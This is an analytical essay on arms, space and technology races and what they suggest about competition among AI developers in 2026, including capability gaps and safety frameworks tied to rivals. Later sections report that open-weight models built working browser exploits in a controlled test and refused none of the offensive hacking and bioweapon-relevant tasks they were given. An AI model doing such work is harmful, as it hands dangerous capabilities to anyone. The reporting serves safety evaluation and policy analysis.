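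### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind. Over the next four years, American intelligence agencies repeatedly changed their estimate of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have ready to fire in mid-1961:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 |
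|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| True number | 4 |

Most of these estimates appear in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and the June figure appears in a memorandum published by the State Department. The journalist Fred Kaplan gave the true number at a forum recorded in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The United States had 42 ICBMs by then, according to the force tables in the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. The missile gap was therefore about ten to one in America's favour.

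The agencies had hardly any evidence. They could follow Soviet test flights, but they couldn't see whether factories were mass-producing missiles or where the army was putting them. According to the CIA history, analysts decided that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but military planners needed some.

Where evidence was missing, self-interest partly shaped American estimates of Soviet missile strength. In 1960 the Air Force, which would get more bombers and missiles if the threat was large, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected about 50. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that even the lower estimate was far too high. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tried to be cautious by testing their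 conclusions against an attack with only 150 or 250 missiles. They did not know that other agencies expected as few as 50.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. The historian Tim Naftali, who has studied the records of the Soviet leadership, told the Kennedy Library forum that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumer goods. He would rely on missiles that were still years away. Until then he would bluff, because he feared that the United States would exploit his weakness if it knew about it.

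Emery-Xu and colleagues instead write that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and so could build missiles slowly. That may describe 1957, when the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM and the United States was more than a year from a full success. It doesn't fit 1960 or 1961, and Naftali's account better explains the bluffing.

The Soviet Union was careless even though it knew it was behind. In October 1960, a fuelled prototype of a new ICBM, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad in Kazakhstan while technicians were working on it. More than 70 people died, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, who had pressed for a launch without first draining the fuel. The R-16 was one of the second-generation missiles that Khrushchev hoped would make his boasts true.

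Fear of being behind clearly sped up American weapons development. According to Bird and Bird, the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after Sputnik. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a risky development strategy, but building many missiles doesn't show that anyone built them less carefully.

The bombers provide better evidence. The Air Force feared that Soviet missiles would destroy its planes on the ground, so it kept some in the air, armed with nuclear weapons. In January 1961 one broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. But the Air Force had other reasons to like these flights. Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, notes that pilots loved to fly and that constant use would wear out the bombers sooner, which strengthened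 the case for new ones. The flights also continued for years after the missile gap had disappeared, so a mistaken belief can explain only why they began.

### After the error came to light

The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In February 1961, Defense Secretary McNamara told reporters that the Soviet Union probably had no more ICBMs than the United States. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* describes the uproar that followed, which embarrassed President Kennedy because he had campaigned on the claim that the United States was behind in missiles. By September, most of the intelligence agencies agreed in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50.

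If fear of losing had been the only reason to build missiles, the United States could now have stopped. It had 600 Minuteman missiles on order. Instead of cutting that number, McNamara proposed that autumn to have 1,000 by 1967, including 100 on trains. The Air Force had asked for 2,600. (Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had thought that 20 to 40 ICBMs would be enough.)

In 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reported that most of Kennedy's advisers thought the planned missile build-up exceeded what "can be justified on purely military grounds". New intelligence suggested that a smaller force would be enough. The advisers worried that the build-up might provoke the Soviet Union into a larger one, and that voters had come to believe safety required more missiles every year.

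Two years later, a White House critique of the Pentagon's plans compared three successive budgets. The State Department has since published it, with these figures:

| Year of plan | Planned American missiles | Soviet targets | Main justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1,987 | 1,775 | Destroying Soviet forces |
| 1962 | 2,163 | 1,510 | Limiting damage to the United States |
| 1963 | 1,972 | 1,540 | Guaranteeing the destruction of Soviet society |

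These totals include missiles on submarines. The number of targets fell by 13% between the first plan and the third, and the justification changed each time, but the number of missiles stayed almost the same. The critique suggests that McNamara may have regarded these numbers as the fewest the armed services would accept.

The discovery did have some effect. McNamara rejected much larger requests from the services, and the rate of new orders slowed. He also refused to seek a force that could disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because he thought Soviet leaders would find it intolerable and might start an arms race. He had a respectable argument for building more than he needed at the time, since the Soviet Union could still begin a big programme. By the end of the 1960s it had as many ICBMs as the United States. No one can know whether it would have built so many without the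 American example.

Telling the Soviet Union that its bluff had failed was dangerous. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that the United States was ahead. Naftali told the Kennedy Library forum that nobody in the administration seems to have suggested telling Khrushchev privately, although the Kennedys had a back channel to him. Khrushchev responded by pressuring the United States around the world, and Naftali believes this led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

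The Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba looks like a gamble by a country that was behind and had lost its best way of hiding it. The Soviet Union had few ICBMs but, according to the September estimate, 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, so the missile balance was probably not his only reason. In 1963 the two governments set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. By then both knew who was ahead, but the fright over Cuba seems to have done more to make them cooperate.

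### Germany decides against a crash programme

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the scientists who later worked on the Allied bomb had good reason to fear that Germany was ahead. The German army investigated a bomb but concluded early in 1942 that nobody could build one in time to affect the war, and it handed most of the research back to civilian institutes. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who approved money for a reactor but not for the huge factories a bomb would require.

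Germany stopped competing to build the first atomic bomb, but not because it thought the Allies were ahead. Its physicists thought they led the world. In August 1945, British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists as they heard about Hiroshima, and several at first refused to believe the Americans had built a bomb. The historian Mark Walker has argued that the army's decision to stop competing was reasonable, given what it knew about the cost and how long it expected the war to last.

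The Federation of American Scientists (1994) gives a more flattering explanation, that German scientists quietly agreed to play down the bomb to avoid having to make one for Hitler. The recordings count against this. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker did suggest that they had failed because they hadn't wanted to succeed, but the chemist Otto Hahn replied that he didn't believe it. Von Weizsäcker also said this after the news of Hiroshima, when the group had good reason to look for an honourable explanation.

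A smaller programme was not necessarily safer. In the same month as Speer's briefing, an experimental reactor in Leipzig caught fire and exploded, and Heisenberg and a colleague narrowly escaped. The experimenters knew little about how powdered uranium behaves. Haste can't explain the accident, because the army had already given up on building a bomb in time for the war.

### The Allies discover that they have no rival

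The German decision did not slow the Allies, who didn't know about it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists learned in the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they heard. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission following the armies into Strasbourg found von Weizsäcker's papers, which showed that the German project was still at an early stage.

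The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, carried on at full speed after very clear news that Germany was out of the race. It tested a bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. Only one scientist is known to have left the project because of the news about Germany.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he said that he had long doubted whether Germany could build a bomb, but stayed because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". He resigned when he learned in late 1944 that Germany no longer had a chance of winning the race.

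The Nuclear Museum gives two other reasons for Rotblat leaving the project. Rotblat said that General Leslie Groves, who ran it, had told a dinner party in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Conversations with the physicist Niels Bohr had also convinced Rotblat that an arms race would follow. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, adds that the common version of the story is too simple and that it only became public when Rotblat wrote about it in 1985. At the time, Rotblat told colleagues he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, who was missing in Poland.

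In his 1985 article, Rotblat named scientific curiosity as the most common reason the other scientists stayed. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. In September 1944, before the news from Strasbourg arrived, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Groves's reported remark suggests that he was also thinking about the Soviet Union, and by 1945 several of Truman's advisers hoped the bomb would strengthen their position with Stalin. The project had cost about two billion dollars, which its managers would have to justify to Congress.

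A new deadline then replaced the old one. The army planned to invade Japan in November 1945, and Truman was due to meet Stalin at Potsdam in July. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, later described intense pressure to test the bomb before that meeting. The test took place the day before the meeting opened, in doubtful weather, and fallout drifted over nearby ranches whose owners had received no warning.

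Care inside the laboratory did not obviously improve either. In January 1945, physicists at Los Alamos began dropping a piece of enriched uranium through a hole in a larger one, so that the two could briefly sustain a chain reaction. They compared this to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon. The first fatal accident with a bomb core came in August 1945, a few days after Japan announced its surrender, and the second in May 1946. Both physicists who died were doing delicate experiments by hand, though they were no longer racing Germany or Japan. Habits formed during the war probably explain the accidents better than any belief about a rival.

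### The race to the Moon

Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961. The Soviet Union, which had put the first man in space a month earlier, did not formally adopt the same goal until August 1964. Asif Siddiqi's history *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) describes an underfunded Soviet programme whose chief designers spent years competing against one another.

While the Soviet Union could still hope to win the space race, it took serious risks. In October 1964 it flew three men in a capsule designed for one, to beat the Americans' first two-man flight. The crew had no room for spacesuits and no means of escape if the rocket failed at launch. In April 1967 it launched Vladimir Komarov in the new Soyuz spacecraft, although all three earlier test craft had suffered serious failures. Komarov died when his parachute did not open properly.

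The Americans were hurrying too. In January 1967, three astronauts died in a launch-pad fire in a cabin filled with pure oxygen and flammable material. In 1968 NASA, the American space agency, decided to send Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, even though the rocket's previous flight, without a crew, had gone badly. The lunar lander was late, so the crew could not fly their planned mission, but NASA's managers also knew that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon.

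The Soviet Union had a spacecraft for a crewed flight around the Moon and a last chance to go first. In November 1968 the cabin of an uncrewed test craft lost air on the way back from the Moon, and the craft crashed. The Soviet leadership did not send a crew. This does not fit well with the idea that a side close to defeat will risk anything. Komarov's death may have made officials more cautious, and losing another crew would have been more embarrassing than coming second.

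The Soviets were less cautious with the N1, the giant rocket meant for their Moon landing. To save time and money, engineers never built a stand to test-fire its complete 30-engine first stage before launch. The first N1 failed in February 1969. The second fell back and destroyed its launch pad on 3 July, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed.

The programme continued for five years after the race ended. Engineers launched two more N1s, in 1971 and 1972, and lost both. They prepared a fifth with engines that, unlike the earlier ones, they could test individually before flight. The government suspended the programme in 1974 before that rocket could fly. By then, the programme's managers had changed their goal to longer stays on the Moon than Apollo's.

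The end of a deadline may explain why the Soviet Union took more time and used testable engines, but rebuilding the launch pad took more than a year anyway, and two failures in a row would have taught most engineers to test more. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was rushing another project, a space station meant to beat the American Skylab into orbit, which it launched in April 1971. In June, the first crew to live on the station died when their cabin lost air on the way home. Once again, three men had flown without spacesuits because the cabin had no room for suits.

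Soviet officials denied that they had been trying to send people to the Moon. Many Western commentators believed them, and some concluded that the United States had been racing against itself. The Soviet press acknowledged the programme only in 1989. The denial presented a defeat as a wise decision not to compete, and it was easy to make because the government had always kept its N1 Moon rocket secret. It would have been a poor guide to what Soviet leaders believed in 1969 or what their engineers were still doing.

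The United States slowed its lunar program after winning the race to the Moon. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970, and the Apollo 13 accident that April made the danger of the missions clear. But the Vietnam War and other demands on the federal budget were already limiting NASA's funding, which had begun to fall in 1967.

In July 1975 an Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft docked in orbit. To prepare, the two sides had to share details they would once have guarded, including the cause of the 1971 Soyuz deaths. The end of the race to the Moon probably helped, because neither side could now lose it by cooperating. Kennedy had proposed a joint Moon expedition in 1963 without result. But Nixon and the Soviet government agreed on the 1975 flight in 1972 as part of a wider effort to improve relations, which also produced the first treaty limiting nuclear missiles.

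### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union, and a British-French partnership each tried to build a supersonic airliner. The Soviet Tu-144 flew first, on the last day of 1968, two months before the British-French Concorde. The American Boeing 2707 would have been larger and faster than both, but Boeing had not finished a prototype by early 1971.

Supporters of the American supersonic airliner warned Congress that abandoning it would surrender a market, jobs and American leadership in aviation. Congress still stopped the money in March 1971. The United States was clearly behind in the race, but the plane's opponents mostly argued that it wasn't worth building. They thought it would cost too much, people would not tolerate sonic booms and its exhaust might damage the upper atmosphere.

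Those who doubted that the supersonic race was worth winning were right. Only two airlines ever flew Concorde, with seven planes each, while Boeing sold large numbers of its slower 747. For the United States, coming last was probably better than winning. Enmity, in the sense used earlier, was low, since nobody in Congress had to regard a successful Concorde as a disaster. The United States was behind, but it had other airliners to sell and could leave the race without taking risks to catch up.

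The Soviet Union won the race to fly a supersonic airliner with the Tu-144, but kept hurrying the programme afterwards. A Tu-144 broke up at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing its six crew and eight people on the ground. Investigators never gave the public a satisfactory explanation, and one theory is that the crew attempted a violent manoeuvre to outdo Concorde. The Tu-144 began carrying mail in December 1975, less than four weeks before Concorde took its first paying passengers. It did not carry passengers until November 1977, and the airline ended that service after seven months and 55 flights, soon after another crash.

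The Tu-144's early lead had no value unless the plane also entered service, so winning one stage did not ease the pressure to hurry. A government that wanted a working airline more than a record might have waited longer. But a slower programme would not have solved all of the Tu-144's problems, because the plane was extremely difficult to build and Soviet industry lacked some of the materials and electronics that Concorde used.

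### Copying IBM

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had some excellent computers, including the BESM-6, but its institutes produced many designs that could not run one another's programs. IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964, a family of machines of different sizes that all ran the same software. In December 1967 the Soviet government ordered the development of its own family, and by the end of 1969 it had decided to copy IBM's design.

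Leading Soviet designers objected to copying IBM's design. Sergei Lebedev, who had built the BESM-6, wanted to keep designing original machines, and others preferred to work with the British company ICL. The officials who chose IBM's design hoped to use the large amount of software already written for it. East Germany, one of several allies that joined the project, had also begun to copy IBM.

The Soviet Union stopped trying to lead in general-purpose computers but kept building them, copying IBM's designs without permission. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced its next generation. Copying also ruled out the gamble that Cabral's model of research predicts for a laggard, which is to try something different from the leader. Reproducing an older design can reduce the risk of failure, but a country that does this can't expect to get ahead.

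Critics have blamed the decision for the later weakness of Soviet computing, but it is hard to be sure, because the same factories struggled to produce reliable parts, which independent designs would also have needed. The Soviet Union did not concede in every area. Lebedev's institute went on to design its own computers for missile defence and other military uses, where being behind was less acceptable.

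The case is mainly evidence about the speed side of the speed-safety trade-off. Officials never had to decide how much danger to accept in order to catch up, because a bad mainframe wastes money but rarely endangers the public.

### Comparing the cases

| Competitor | Belief about its position | True position | Speed afterwards | Care afterwards | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, missiles, 1957–61 | Behind | Ahead by 1961 | Rose sharply | Armed bombers kept in the air | Air Force interests, elections |
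| United States, missiles, after 1961 | Ahead | Ahead | Orders slowed, large build-up continued | Bomber flights continued | Pressure from the services, fear of a later Soviet build-up |
| Soviet Union, missiles, to 1962 | Behind | Behind | Hurried to build new missiles | Fatal explosion, then the Cuban gamble | Tight budget, defence of Cuba |
| Germany, bomb, 1942 | Nobody can finish in time | Soon far behind | No crash programme | No clear change | Cost, expected length of the war |
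| Allies, bomb, from late 1944 | No German rival | Far ahead | No slowdown | No clear change | Japan, Soviet Union, money already spent |
| Soviet Union, Moon, to 1969 | Able to win | Increasingly behind | Hurried | Crewed flights after failed tests, but none around the Moon | Rival designers, too little money |
| Soviet Union, Moon, after Apollo 11 | Lost | Lost | Slowed, then stopped | Better engine tests, but haste on the space station | Destroyed launch pad, repeated failures |
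| United States, airliner, 1971 | Behind | Behind | Stopped | Not applicable | Cost, noise, pollution |
| Soviet Union, airliner, 1968–78 | Ahead, but Concorde close | First to fly, not first with passengers | Hurried | Two crashes | Difficult design, weak industry |
| Soviet Union, computers, late 1960s | Behind | Behind | Copied the leader | Little at stake | Existing software, allies' plans |

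Germany's bomb programme, the American airliner programme and Soviet computing all fit the idea that a competitor who falls behind may stop competing, but belief in defeat does not fully explain any of them. German leaders thought that no country would build the bomb in time to use it in the war, Congress doubted that the airliner was worth having, and Soviet officials wanted IBM's software. Historians can document these practical reasons more easily than discouragement, which officials have little reason to record.

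Once a leader learned that its lead was secure, its next steps seem to have depended on whether it had another reason to continue. After NASA beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, it had few supporters willing to pay for more landings. The Manhattan Project still had the war against Japan as a reason to continue, and the Air Force had a list of Soviet targets. Models in which a secure leader becomes careful usually leave out such reasons.

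The worst Soviet accidents happened in programmes under pressure to be first or to catch up. This supports the link between a close race and carelessness, but less strongly than it appears to. Programmes run more test flights in a race, so they would have more accidents even if each flight were equally safe. Soviet censors also hid accidents for decades, and historians may not have found all of those in the quieter programmes. Komarov's death and the Los Alamos accidents are memorable, but nobody has comparable yearly records of how many precautions each programme skipped.

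Five races is a small sample, and most of the evidence comes from the Soviet Union and the United States. These are also races that people remember, often because somebody died or the result was a surprise, so the list would probably miss a government that quietly decided it had lost and closed a small, safe programme.

Money and politics changed at the same time as beliefs. NASA's budget was already falling before Apollo 11. Sergei Korolev, the Soviet Union's most capable rocket designer, died in 1966, which may have hurt the N1 Moon rocket more than any fear of the Americans did. Détente led to limits on missiles as well as the joint flight of 1975, and it would have encouraged cooperation even without the Moon race.

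The best test would be a sudden discovery about a rival while everything else stayed the same. The Strasbourg papers of 1944 and the missile estimate of September 1961 come closest, and neither led to a large, immediate cut in effort. But both partly confirmed what leaders already suspected. Allied leaders had begun to think about Japan before Strasbourg, and McNamara had doubted the missile gap for months.

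## What AI companies and governments do when they think they are ahead or behind

Late in 2026, the best Chinese AI models were about three to seven months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. The gaps between the leading American companies were usually much smaller. No archives on this race are open, so outsiders have to infer what the competitors believe from their statements, the rules they set themselves and what they give up.

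### How large the gaps are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which developers keep on systems they control. This comparison also roughly indicates the gap between China and the United States, because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open models' scores on a general index of ability with the dates when a publicly available closed model first did as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

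Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November. By this method, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Someone can therefore make the race look close by quoting the figure from a release day, or make the leader look safe by waiting a month.

*Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses the group's own index and gives an average lag of about three months in a note from October 2025 and four months in one from May 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months before. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight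 Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag of two slightly older Chinese models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The difference in resources is much larger. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to a later *Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

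None of these figures gives a competitor's true position. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Comparing open models with closed ones leaves out any closed Chinese model. A lag in months shows when the leader passed a certain point, but not how long the laggard would need to overtake the leader.

The order among the American companies keeps changing. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released six weeks before Gemini. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Epoch equates 8 points with about four months, so the 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is worth roughly ten weeks.

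Even careful measurement leaves some doubt about who is ahead. After Epoch changed its statistical method, it gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

If full precautions take six months, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 did, then Kimi's lag of 93 days is a gap of 0.51 in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and Google's six weeks are a gap of 0.23. At an enmity of 0.8, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.64 against the Chinese laggard but only 0.29 against Google.

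If the American companies hardly minded each other's success, the order would be reversed. At an enmity of 0.3, competition from Google would allow a safety level of 0.77, and competition from the Chinese company would limit safety more. So a company can be under more pressure from a distant rival it fears than from a close one whose success it could accept.

### Lost, close and won

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the AI contest with China was "already over in my opinion" and that the United States would have no fighting chance in 15 to 20 years. He blamed a slow bureaucracy, Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon and long debates about AI ethics, and he wanted the Pentagon to move faster.

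Chaillan can't have meant "over" literally, since he was calling for a change of course and later founded a company that sells AI tools to the government. In December 2021 the Pentagon ordered a merger of its data and AI offices, but nothing suggests that his remark caused it. A national commission had already called for faster military use of AI that March. His forecast runs until at least 2036, so nobody can judge it yet, but five years after he made it, the United States was still ahead.

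By June 2025, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, was describing the race as close. He estimated that China was three to six months behind and warned that heavy regulation could slow American companies and let China take the market.

That November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". He pointed to cheap energy in China and complained about the rules American states were writing. Within hours, Nvidia issued a softer statement in which Huang said China was "nanoseconds behind America".

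Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use, and Huang had spent months asking for permission to sell more of them to China. In December 2025, Trump gave him much of what he wanted by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there and, in the same week, signing an order against state AI laws. The government had been considering both steps before Huang spoke, so the timing doesn't show that officials believed him. Their decision to let China buy better chips also suggests they didn't think it was about to win.

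By September 2026, Trump was saying the race was nearly won. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote him as promising not to stifle AI because "we're leading by a lot". He also said the race would have no "second place". The gap Epoch measured had barely changed since Sacks called the race close, so the change in tone probably came from something other than measurements of that kind.

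All four men wanted fewer obstacles for American developers, though one thought the race was lost, another that it was close, another that China would win, and another that his own country was well ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, gave similar advice in January 2025. According to Transformer, he used a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War", and it linked to a letter about the risk of falling behind. About a week later, DeepSeek's new model strengthened this argument. A LawAI commentary sets out the reasoning that DeepSeek showed China had drawn level, so the United States had to race harder.

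If people who disagree about who is ahead recommend the same policy, their beliefs about who is ahead probably did not lead them to it. They disagree more about chip export controls, where their interests also differ. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wanted to sell to China, while Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants to keep the controls. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid squandering it.

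Officials' public statements may also differ from their private views. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) reported that the administration publicly resisted regulation because of the race with China, but that officials privately admitted they couldn't leave the companies entirely alone. Fears about cyberattacks had already led them to improvise rules for new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

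### What China's developers are competing for

Official targets give some support to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's view that China cares more about using AI than about reaching AGI first. In August 2025, China's State Council called for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that thought everything depended on reaching AGI first would be unlikely to make adoption its main public goal.

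Developers also compete on price. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model was three points behind the best closed one on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Someone who needs a model to summarise documents may not care that a better one exists, so a developer in second place can do well by winning such customers.

However, Chinese developers may have chosen this contest because they can't win the other one. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said American laboratories could devote vast computing power to research, while his team needed most of its own just to serve customers. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said the gap might even be widening.

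These remarks deserve more weight than most claims about the race. Z.ai had sold shares to the public for the first time that same week, and its founder had every reason to tell investors that it was catching up. (A shortage of chips is a respectable excuse for being behind, so the remarks were not entirely against the speakers' interests.)

A 20% chance leaves real hope of winning, so Lin's view places Alibaba among the competitors that are behind but able to win, for whom a gamble looks most attractive. Giving away a model's weights is the kind of gamble Cabral described, because the laggard tries something the leader doesn't. The company gives up some revenue but may gain users worldwide.

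This bet can also harm outsiders, unlike a bet on a different superconductor. In a controlled test reported by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A developer half a year behind can therefore still make a dangerous tool available to anyone, and it can't take the tool back. Models of the race in which only the winner's carelessness matters omit this risk.

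### Companies that stopped trying

A few AI companies have given up on building the most capable models, and in most cases their leaders joined a stronger company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had raised $1.3 billion the year before to compete with OpenAI. Amazon hired the leaders of Adept that June. In August, Google hired the founders of Character.AI, which said it would rely more on other companies' models.

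Early in 2025, Kai-Fu Lee's Chinese company 01.AI stopped training very large models and began selling services built on DeepSeek's models. It gave up its place near the front of the race but kept its customers.

These decisions fit the discouragement effect. They also fit Schweller's account of joining the stronger side for profit, since the founders and investors were well paid. But a shortage of money explains the decisions about as well as discouragement does, because the cost of training a leading model was rising fast and none of these companies had enough revenue to pay for it.

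When AI companies dropped out of the race, their researchers went on working for competitors with more computing power, which doesn't support the hope that an exit calms the race. Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders, became a technical leader of Google's Gemini models while Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, an exit that strengthens the runner-up leaves the leader less room to be careful.

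Leaving the race did not make Character.AI noticeably safer at first, either. It barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots only in November 2025, after families had sued it over the deaths of teenagers. Lawsuits and public anger seem to have prompted the ban, rather than the company's decision to leave the race.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Several companies have safety policies that depend partly on what they believe about their rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a dangerous model. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax those safeguards if another developer releases a similar model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and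 keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, is looser. It says that some precautions do little good unless everyone takes them, and that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Anthropic's October 2024 policy had an exemption of this kind in a footnote. Its 2026 policy adds a promise to delay a dangerous model if the company has a significant lead.

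The clauses respond to different facts about a rival:

| Company | What triggers the clause | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May fall, but not to the rival's level |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | May fall |
| Anthropic | Anthropic has clear evidence of a significant lead | Rises |

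Anthropic's clause would have it act much like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes as much care as its lead allows. The clause may rarely apply in practice. Anthropic led by about ten weeks in November 2026, by the estimate above, and it is hard to call a lead of that size clear evidence that no competitor will have a similar model soon.

OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival releases, so a careless rival has some influence over the leader's precautions even if it is far behind. Open models that refuse nothing and match the best closed models of a few months earlier come close to the situation the clause describes. OpenAI's four conditions limit the damage, and outsiders would at least hear about a change because OpenAI must announce it.

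A developer that is behind can also use its position to justify looser safety standards. In its February 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If criminals can already use a stronger model, a weaker one adds little danger, so a developer in third or fourth place can release models that would have been unacceptable from the leader. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but if several developers rely on it, together they can make dangerous abilities easy to obtain and impossible to withdraw.

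### Whether trailing developers take less care

Independent safety ratings are mostly higher for the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on safety. In December 2025, the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba a D or D−.

A test of actual behaviour supports the same conclusion. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could be used for weapons. The model was only a few months behind the closed models it was compared with, and it refused none of the tasks.

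This evidence doesn't show that being behind made these developers careless. The panel mostly grades what companies publish, and Chinese companies publish less in English and answer to a government that writes its own safety rules. Developers of open models also have less reason to spend money on refusals, because users can train them away. Anthropic's founders started the company because they were worried about safety, years before it was ahead.

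Lack of money is a weaker explanation. Meta and xAI had enormous budgets in 2025 and still scored badly.

In December 2025, researchers at Stanford and other universities scored AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. IBM, which doesn't try to build the most capable models, got 95, while the average was about 41 and xAI got 14. IBM's score is only weak evidence for the prediction that developers who are behind relax about the race. IBM sells to banks and other cautious businesses that want to know how a model was made, so it would probably have disclosed a lot wherever it stood in the race.

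Companies in the lead have also been slow to publish safety reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro topped a popular ranking when Google released it in March 2025, but Google took about three weeks to publish even a short safety document. xAI launched Grok 4 that July with some of the best test results of any model, and didn't publish a safety report until August.

Comparing the same company at different times is more informative, because its founders' views, its country and its customers stay roughly the same. The best-known example is Google after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had led much of AI research, but its managers began to fear for its search business. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

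In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that some employees had begged Google not to launch Bard and that a manager had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. The manager disputed this account, saying she had passed the decision to senior executives, who chose a limited experimental release. Either way, Google had been cautious about releasing chatbots and became less cautious within months of falling behind.

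This fits Stafford and colleagues' account, in which competitors who are behind but can still win have the strongest reason to sacrifice safety for speed. But this is one case, and Google might have released a chatbot anyway after ChatGPT showed how many people wanted one.

### The calls to slow down

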